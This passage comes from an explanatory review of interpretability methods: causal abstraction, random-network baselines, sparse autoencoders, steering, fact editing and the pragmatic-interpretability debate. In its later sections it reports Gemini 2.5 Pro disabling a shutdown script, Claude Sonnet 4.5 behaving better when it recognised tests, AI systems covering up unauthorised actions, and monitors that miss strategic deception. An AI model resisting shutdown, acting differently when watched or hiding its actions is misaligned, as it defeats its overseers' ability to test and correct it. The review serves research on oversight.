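| Individual neurons | Each variable has neurons of its own | Usually the lowest |
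| Linear | Each variable has directions of its own | Much lower in the third layer |
| Non-linear | A variable may take any form | Nearly perfect in every layer |

A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the network no longer holds the intermediate results in an accessible form by the third layer, but with non-linear maps would find them everywhere. The most flexible map also reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy in a network with random weights.

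The results for language models are starker. In the name task, non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained Pythia models. They also matched the algorithm, though less closely, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the largest map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

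These maps have practical limits. One algorithm for the shapes task stayed at about 50%, apparently because the maps were too small to extract the variable it needs. Sutter and colleagues also tested the maps for the name task on names absent from the maps' training data, and the scores were low. A map that had captured a real mechanism should also have worked for new names, so testing on new names is a simple and valuable check. Passing it isn't sufficient evidence of a real mechanism, because some flexible maps did succeed on new examples that resembled their training data.

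One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that the model represents the variable linearly. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But researchers have strong evidence that models represent some concepts non-linearly. For those concepts, a linear test can reject a correct description, while allowing non-linear maps risks accepting a wrong one. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

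Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. An older debate about probes, which can also perform part of the computation themselves, stalled on the same question. This problem also casts doubt on recent gains by non-linear methods in benchmark searches for variables, unless those methods fail on random networks.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for the number of tests.

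*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness. To demonstrate this, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, an early language model from Google, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and compared the activations with the sentiment of each sentence. Several patterns in the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual significance threshold, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss because its accuracy is not a statistical accident.

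The proposed remedy is to compare a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. The researchers repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A basic test therefore doesn't need many copies.

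The researchers applied this test to three well-known probes, with 100 random copies each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The model's token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers scored clearly above the random ones.

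These results show that a probe's accuracy reflects both what the model has computed and what was already in its input, and that comparing that accuracy with guessing can't separate the two. Much of the information about sentiment and grammar is in the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers. The results don't show that BERT's layers lack this information.

A random baseline can expose a false discovery, but it can't choose between rival descriptions of a trained network. The paper therefore proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are under consideration and how to measure an error. If $q$ is a question about the network $\mathfrak{C}$, such as what it will output after a certain swap, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, then the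 expected error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where $D$ measures how far the two answers differ. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case. If the questions are interchange interventions and $D$ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, then the accuracy equals $1 - L$.

This way of stating the problem distinguishes four failures that are easy to confuse. A result may vary by chance from one sample to the next. Every explanation considered may fit badly. The measurement may test something other than the claim, as when a researcher reports that a probe can read a concept and concludes that the network computes it. Or several explanations may fit equally well, and more data of the same kind won't help. The paper then recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of whichever one the method happened to return.

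Most interpretability papers report a single circuit or a single accuracy figure, so this would be a substantial change. The formulas make a researcher's choice of questions visible, but they do not prevent the researcher from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper exempts studies of what people understand and exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

### Features that depend on the random seed

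Sparse autoencoders, for example, return one answer out of many. Their training starts from random weights, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. With dictionaries of 131,000 features for one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The problem occurred in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. It was worse in TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, than in an older type that penalises large feature values. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

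Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

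A group of unstable features seems to cover a small subspace that recurs across seeds, but each autoencoder run divides it up differently, much as two people can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. A description of the subspace can therefore be reproducible even when descriptions of its individual features are not.

Researchers can guard against this by training several autoencoders with different seeds and relying on the features that recur. This assumes that recurring features belong to the model, but they could also come from the text or the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. So even a feature that appears under every seed has to pass a comparison with random networks.

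### What the remedies assume

Using a random baseline assumes that randomising the weights destroys the mechanism in question and leaves everything else alone. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the token embeddings and randomising only the later layers, as in the test with latitude and longitude, shows what those layers add. Other baselines randomise a single block or use a partly trained copy, and each isolates a different contribution. A description might pass one comparison and fail another, so a report that it "beat the random baseline" means little unless it specifies the baseline.

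Several kinds of intervention together can distinguish descriptions that a single test can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a small system in which an input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher ablates $B$, the output is still correct, so $A$ alone appears to be a perfect circuit. $B$ alone also appears to be a perfect circuit, as do $A$ and $B$ together.

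Now suppose the researcher sets $X$ to 0 and forces $A$ to 1. The output becomes 1, but someone who believed that $B$ was the whole circuit would have predicted 0. Similarly, forcing $B$ to 1 refutes the description that mentions only $A$. Only the description with both components is left.

This remedy requires researchers to know which interventions will separate the candidates. They do in the example, but in a large network the backup pathways may operate only in contexts that nobody has thought to test. The remedy also conflicts with the earlier advice to keep a network in its natural states. In normal operation $A$ and $B$ are always equal, so researchers can separate the candidates only by putting the system in a state it never reaches by itself. Researchers sometimes have to accept an unnatural intervention like this, and then they need other evidence that it hasn't activated a pathway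 the network doesn't normally use.

The $A$ and $B$ example also shows the danger of preferring the smallest description. The two smallest circuits, $A$ alone and $B$ alone, both make wrong predictions. They are also symmetrical, so no general preference for simplicity could choose between them.

Simplicity can still single out one description under certain conditions. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) study language models and diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They assume that text and images arise from a hierarchy of hidden variables, in which higher-level concepts restrict how lower-level ones combine. They then prove that a learned representation can be equivalent to the true hidden variables if it is as simple as possible, in a precise sense defined by constraints on sparsity or compression. In experiments, they apply such constraints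 to existing models, extract hierarchies of concepts and use them to steer the output.

That is a stronger guarantee than sparse autoencoders usually offer, but it depends on the assumed hierarchy. If real text or images have a different structure, the simplest representation may not be the true one. The guarantee also applies to the variables that produced the data, and a network might predict the data well without using those variables in its own computation. The steering experiments only partly address this problem, because controlling a concept does not establish how the model represents it.

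## How interpretability differs from a method that works

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be more polite. Its engineers collect polite and rude replies to the same customer messages, run the model on both sets, and average the activations at one layer for each set. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector,

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{polite}} - \bar{h}_{\text{rude}}.$$

While the chatbot writes, the engineers add a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha w$. Raters find the replies more polite as $\alpha$ grows, so the engineers can reliably control politeness. The ratings do little to support the further claim that the model represents politeness along $w$.

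The polite replies in the collection were probably also longer and more apologetic than the rude ones. The vector contains all of these differences, and any of them could have improved the ratings. A collection of personal letters might have produced a different vector that worked just as well. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a vector that steers a model towards refusal or politeness gives researchers a way to influence the model's behaviour. Calling the politeness vector the model's own politeness variable means claiming that the model computes this quantity and relies on it when choosing words. That claim needs evidence that the vector works on other kinds of text, affects little besides politeness, and combines with the rest of the computation as the description implies.

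For the chatbot, the engineers could check whether:

- the activations already lie further along $w$ when the unsteered model is polite;
- removing the part of the activations along $w$ makes the unsteered model ruder;
- swapping in the value along $w$ from a polite reply changes a blunt reply's tone but not its facts;
- adding $w$ together with a vector for brevity produces replies that are both short and polite.

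The vector could fail all four checks and still raise the ratings, for example by activating a path that the model doesn't normally use.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about internals using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels, and evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Their example is refusal:

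| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusals? | Refusal can be read off this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change works under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
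| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model gave a harmful answer, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have prevented this answer | What the same change would do on other prompts |

Activations $h$ are associated with refusal $y$ when $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. A probe can establish this association, but something in an earlier layer, such as a judgement that the request is harmful, might affect both the activations and the refusal. An interventional claim rules out this hidden common cause because it concerns $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$, where "do" marks an intervention that sets the activations to $\tilde h$.

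The result of an intervention is usually an average, which can hide what happens on individual prompts. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, and a steering vector raises this to 80. The vector may have turned 20 harmful answers into refusals, or it may have turned 30 harmful answers into refusals and 10 refusals into harmful answers. Someone who wants to know whether the vector would have prevented a particular incident needs to distinguish these cases.

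A doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different drug, but a researcher can rerun a neural network on the same prompt, with the same random draws, and change one activation. This answers a counterfactual question about that activation. People usually care about a different kind of question, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful and everything else had stayed the same. To answer that, the researcher needs to know which activations encode the recognition and which other quantities to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues consider guarantees about such counterfactuals exceptionally difficult to obtain, and leave open when swapping activations answers a question of this kind.

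Their scheme also shows how easily a description can go beyond its evidence. A sparse autoencoder finds a set of features that reconstructs activations well, and an automated label predicts when a feature will be active. Both are associational results, but researchers often present them as discoveries of the model's concepts. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only one responsible for a behavior.

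To find out how common this is, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. For each claim, they compared the level of the method with the level the wording suggested. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They assigned levels to common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure measures how often wording is ambiguous, not how many findings are false. They attribute the mismatch to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field.

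### Control without a description

Prompting is the simplest example of control without understanding. The engineers could tell the chatbot to be polite, and it would probably comply, but they would learn nothing about its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and with several methods that change activations directly.

The experiments used two layers in each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the labels of an existing sparse autoencoder's features. Methods that learn from examples received 144 per concept, half of them replies that included the concept and half ordinary replies.

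The steered models then answered everyday instructions. Another language model gave each reply a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it followed the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets no credit. Each method's steering strength was chosen on half of the instructions and tested on the other half.

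Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that act on activations, only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was competitive with these two. It learns a single direction for both detecting a concept and producing it. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the simple difference between averages, both at steering and at detecting whether a text contained a concept. The internal methods were better at detection than at steering, and the difference between averages was among the best at detection.

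In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train language models to follow instructions. They accept that this unfairness doesn't matter for most practical uses. A company that only wants a polite chatbot has no reason to choose a weaker method just because people can read its features.

Their main objection is that a feature can fail to steer towards its labelled concept because the label is wrong, even if the feature has a clear effect of its own. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore made new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom active in others. A feature for sport in general would have been active in most of the baseball posts, but also in posts about tennis,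 which would have lowered its score.

The researchers dropped tags with too few posts, dropped features that scored poorly on an existing measure of steering ability, and kept the best 50 pairs of features and labels. With these pairs, sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, on AxBench, but still below prompting.

This is a partial defence of sparse autoencoders. Better labels probably helped, since the features still tended to produce their labelled concepts when Jørgensen and Hansen selected them using only the method's interpretation steps. But they also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while the original benchmark used one for all features. Keeping only the best 50 pairs also changed the task. AxBench tested control over a given list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could choose concepts for which they had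 found a good feature. The result shows that some features are effective controls, but a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

### Readable features that steer no better

If understanding a feature made it more useful, autoencoders with more understandable features should steer a model better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 sparse autoencoders across three language models, five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

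They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score, using 100 features from each autoencoder. To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's coefficient, which, if there are no ties, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

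Across the 4,005 pairs of autoencoders, $\tau$ was 0.298, which means the more interpretable autoencoder of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Interpretability therefore predicts steering only weakly. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, where $\tau$ was 0.54. It was slightly negative at around 520 active features, but that could be chance, since there were only 15 autoencoders at each sparsity level. Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that less sparse autoencoders can steer well too, so the role of sparsity is unsettled.

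Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, which required no description of what the feature meant. Selecting features by the size of this change raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. These averages were also 13% to 41% higher than those from an earlier selection method, though they are still low on a scale that runs to 2.

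After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the most effective features. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because this second correlation uses each autoencoder's percentage improvement instead of its final score. An autoencoder that rises from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.45 improves by only 125%, although the second steers better both before and after. If interpretable autoencoders start with higher scores, the same gain is a smaller percentage for them, and that alone will lower the correlation.

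The interpretability score also covers only what activates a feature, while steering depends on what the feature does to later layers. So the study shows that a good description of what activates a feature is a poor guide to steering, but it doesn't test whether a good description of the feature's effects would be better.

AI agents show the same gap. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the best one for each of 20 concepts, such as text written in Portuguese. The agents could write passages and see which features were active on them. The researchers computed the final scores on texts the agents had not seen, including difficult cases such as English passages about Portuguese.

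The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for separating texts that contained the concept from those that did not, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. On steering, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75. The steering score measures how much more strongly the steered output expressed the concept than the unsteered output or output steered in a random direction, whichever expressed it more strongly. On the judge's scale from 0 to 4, the best agent's features added about 1.3 points and the experts' added about 2.3.

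The comparison favours the experts, because some of their features came from public collections of features known to steer well, while the agents could not try steering before they submitted an answer. The agents had only associational evidence, but the benchmark tested the effects of interventions. It is therefore a poor measure of what agents could do with full access to a model, but a good demonstration of how well anyone can do with associational evidence alone.

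Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues recall predicting that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly at unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. The team decided to lower their priority.

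Their prediction was reasonable, since a person can inspect a short list of features and discard any that look irrelevant. But a readable feature can still be the wrong one to rely on. If most harmful requests in the training data mention weapons, a feature for weapons will detect harmful requests well in that data but miss those about fraud. Joshi and colleagues interpret similar failures elsewhere as cases where the training data had not determined which features should keep working under new conditions.

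The DeepMind team still finds sparse autoencoders useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. For example, sparse autoencoders have helped researchers uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, and find internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. Once researchers have a specific concept in mind, the team recommends building a dataset for that concept instead.

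### Where a fact is and where to change it

Researchers also expected descriptions of location to guide action. They thought that knowing which layer stored a fact would let them change the fact by editing that layer.

In 2022, researchers introduced causal tracing to find such locations. They gave a model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely. Then they restored the original activation at one location and measured how much of the lost probability returned. A large recovery suggested that the location mattered for recalling the fact. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, and the researchers designed an editing method that changed the weights there.

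Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing results were a good guide to where to edit. They used several methods to edit facts at different layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The success of an edit had almost no relationship to the size of the tracing effect at the edited layer. If tracing found the best place to edit, edits would have succeeded more often at layers with larger effects. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the same layers tended to work well regardless of which layer tracing had identified for a particular fact. Adding the tracing results to a prediction based on the layer alone explained at most about 3% more of the variation in success.

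This doesn't prove that the tracing results were wrong, because tracing and editing test different interventions, and the result of one can't substitute for the result of the other. Restoring an activation shows where information can have an effect while the model recalls a fact. An edit has to produce a new answer strong enough to outweigh the old one. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit can do this from a layer that had little to do with the original recall.

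The normally unused directions that Makelov and colleagues found may explain this mismatch. Joshi and colleagues also cite experiments in which edited models went back to the old fact when someone rephrased the question, and in which several edits did not combine properly. By contrast, task vectors, which record how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, can often be added together.

They suggest that part of the difficulty is precision. A classifier needs only enough information to separate two groups. Steering may succeed if it reaches the right general region of the activation space, even if several related concepts share that region. Editing one fact without changing neighbouring facts requires separating them individually. They would like researchers to predict which prompts an edit should affect before making it, but whether anyone can is an open question. Barez and colleagues still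 include editing based on localisation among the safety applications of mechanistic interpretability despite the 2023 result, though a tracing score alone is no longer a good reason to choose a layer.

### The dispute over proxy tasks

These results have changed what some of the largest interpretability teams work on. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, researchers start with a real safety goal, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its developers. They then choose a proxy task, which should let them measure progress towards that goal on current models. They first try the methods that take the least effort, including ones that don't look inside the model.

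The argument draws on the team's experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. The team says it learned far more from the practical tests, even though the results were disappointing.

The leading example of success for pragmatic interpretability comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on these tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for grounding research in such tasks, since simple steering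 had worked better than more complex methods.

The example also depends on a description of what the vector did inside the model. The vector clearly changed the model's behaviour, but interpreting the 8% as misalignment that the tests had missed assumes that the vector weakened the model's recognition of tests and did not cause misbehaviour in some other way. Controls could include steering with random vectors of the same size and independently measuring whether the model still recognised the tests. The true rate could also be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly suppressed that recognition.

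Another of the team's cases needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer environment and had been told that it would shut down after asking for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team had found a causal explanation and a successful intervention, but both concerned the wording of the instructions.

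Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In their joint post, the team is more cautious. They don't rule out that complete reverse engineering could work with more time and money, and they say some researchers should keep trying. Their argument is about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

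Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Over the past year it has shifted to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how models think at different levels of detail.

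One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The method that explained Gemini's behaviour could therefore stop working. Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances led it to act.

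The two teams' positions are close but not identical. Success at a task may be enough to justify a monitor that detects bad behaviour, but an investigation into the cause of an incident has to end in an explanation, even if only of one behaviour. Lindsey describes less interest in a complete account of the network and a growing need for partial ones.

The argument for a complete account has always been about future models. testingthewaters quotes the original case, made by Elhage and colleagues in 2021, that reverse engineering might explain existing safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in powerful models that nobody had built yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed the same hope, writing that researchers might understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. On this view, a method that works on today's tasks may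 not be worth much, because the most dangerous cases will come from models that don't yet exist.

Joshi and colleagues argue more precisely that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also lead to success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. Otherwise, researchers don't know which parts of their success will carry over. Joshi and colleagues don't oppose practical tests, and they present causal analysis as a way to work out when such tests should generalise.

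The DeepMind team itself warns that a lie detector might recognise only cases where a model explicitly reasons that it should lie. Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark full of these cases and fail against strategic deception. If 95 of a benchmark's 100 lies come with explicit reasoning, and the detector catches all of those and no others, it scores 95%. If a later model reasons explicitly before only 20 of its 100 lies, the same detector catches 20%. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways to do well on a proxy without achieving the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy when it stops being informative.

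That is sensible advice, but it relies on researchers thinking of the right differences, just as an intervention test relies on them thinking of the right rival descriptions. A description does have the advantage of stating what the detector responds to. Anyone who knew that this detector responds to explicit plans to lie could predict that it would fail on a model that lies without them.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how the pragmatic approach affects the choice of research. The essay argues that interpretability work has to compete with methods that avoid the overhead of looking inside the model, so the projects that survive are those that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as work that fails by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to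 a statement, and the statement may be invented. That seems too harsh for a method that has led researchers to faulty training data. A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a related worry that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and that nobody could have justified them in advance by their practical effect. The team accepts that this might be true, but expects researchers to do plenty of such work anyway because they enjoy it.

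Cammarata argues against abandoning the larger goal for a different reason, because it may be easier to reach than people thought. If most neurons already have a clear function, researchers can study the network directly, and AI agents can run the many experiments needed to test explanations. This would weaken the pragmatic argument based on slow progress. But Cammarata calls the view a working hypothesis, and understanding what individual neurons do falls far short of an account that would expose deception.

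The disagreement over method is smaller than the labels make it seem. The DeepMind team says that a proxy task can itself be about understanding, for example a falsifiable prediction that follows from a hypothesis about a model. A prediction about an intervention, which the strict definition requires, would qualify. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether partial explanations and useful tools will be enough for the models that matter most, or whether those models will require a far more complete understanding. No experiment on current models can settle that, but probes and edits have repeatedly failed on unfamiliar inputs, which is a reason to doubt that success carries over automatically.

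### Matching the evidence to the claim

Whether effectiveness is enough depends on what someone needs to claim afterwards. Suppose the company's chatbot was rude in 3% of conversations, and with the steering vector it is rude in 0.5% of 10,000 new ones. The engineers can say they have reduced a known fault without knowing what the vector represents. They still need a fair comparison, preferably with a random vector of the same size as a control, and they should check that the chatbot hasn't become less accurate or started agreeing with everything customers say. If a prompt achieves the same reduction, they have little reason to steer.

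To say why the chatbot was rude, the company needs an explanation that makes its own predictions. Perhaps the chatbot copies the tone of angry customers. Steering it towards politeness would reduce the rudeness whether or not this is the cause, so the vector's success isn't evidence either way. A better test is to rewrite an angry message calmly, with the same complaint, and see whether the reply is still rude. This might be all the company needs, as a similar test was for Gemini and the shutdown script.

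Engineers need an account of the model's internals when changing the input can't separate the possible causes. The chatbot might respond to the customer's anger, or to a guess that an angry message is part of a test. Rewriting the message without the anger would remove both. The engineers would have to find where the model represents each one, replace each separately, and see which replacement changes the reply. To explain a single incident, they would have to do this on the conversation where it occurred.

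The hardest claim to support is that the chatbot will behave well in cases nobody has tested. Ordinary testing can support one version of it. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no rude replies, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce such a clean sample less than one time in twenty:

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

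This requires no description of the model, and it covers conversations that nobody has examined. But it covers only conversations of the same kind, with a model that behaves the same way in tests as in real use. It therefore gives no such assurance if the company launches the chatbot in a new country, if customers start trying to provoke it, or if the model can tell a test from a real conversation.

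For those cases, the company needs a reason to believe that whatever makes the chatbot polite will still work. A description could provide one if it identified what produces the polite replies, when that mechanism works and what could override it, and if it had passed tests that rival descriptions failed. Nobody has such a description of a large language model's behaviour as a whole. A developer who has to vouch for a system today can instead make a narrower claim, for instance by releasing the chatbot only in the languages it was tested in and continuing to check samples of real conversations.
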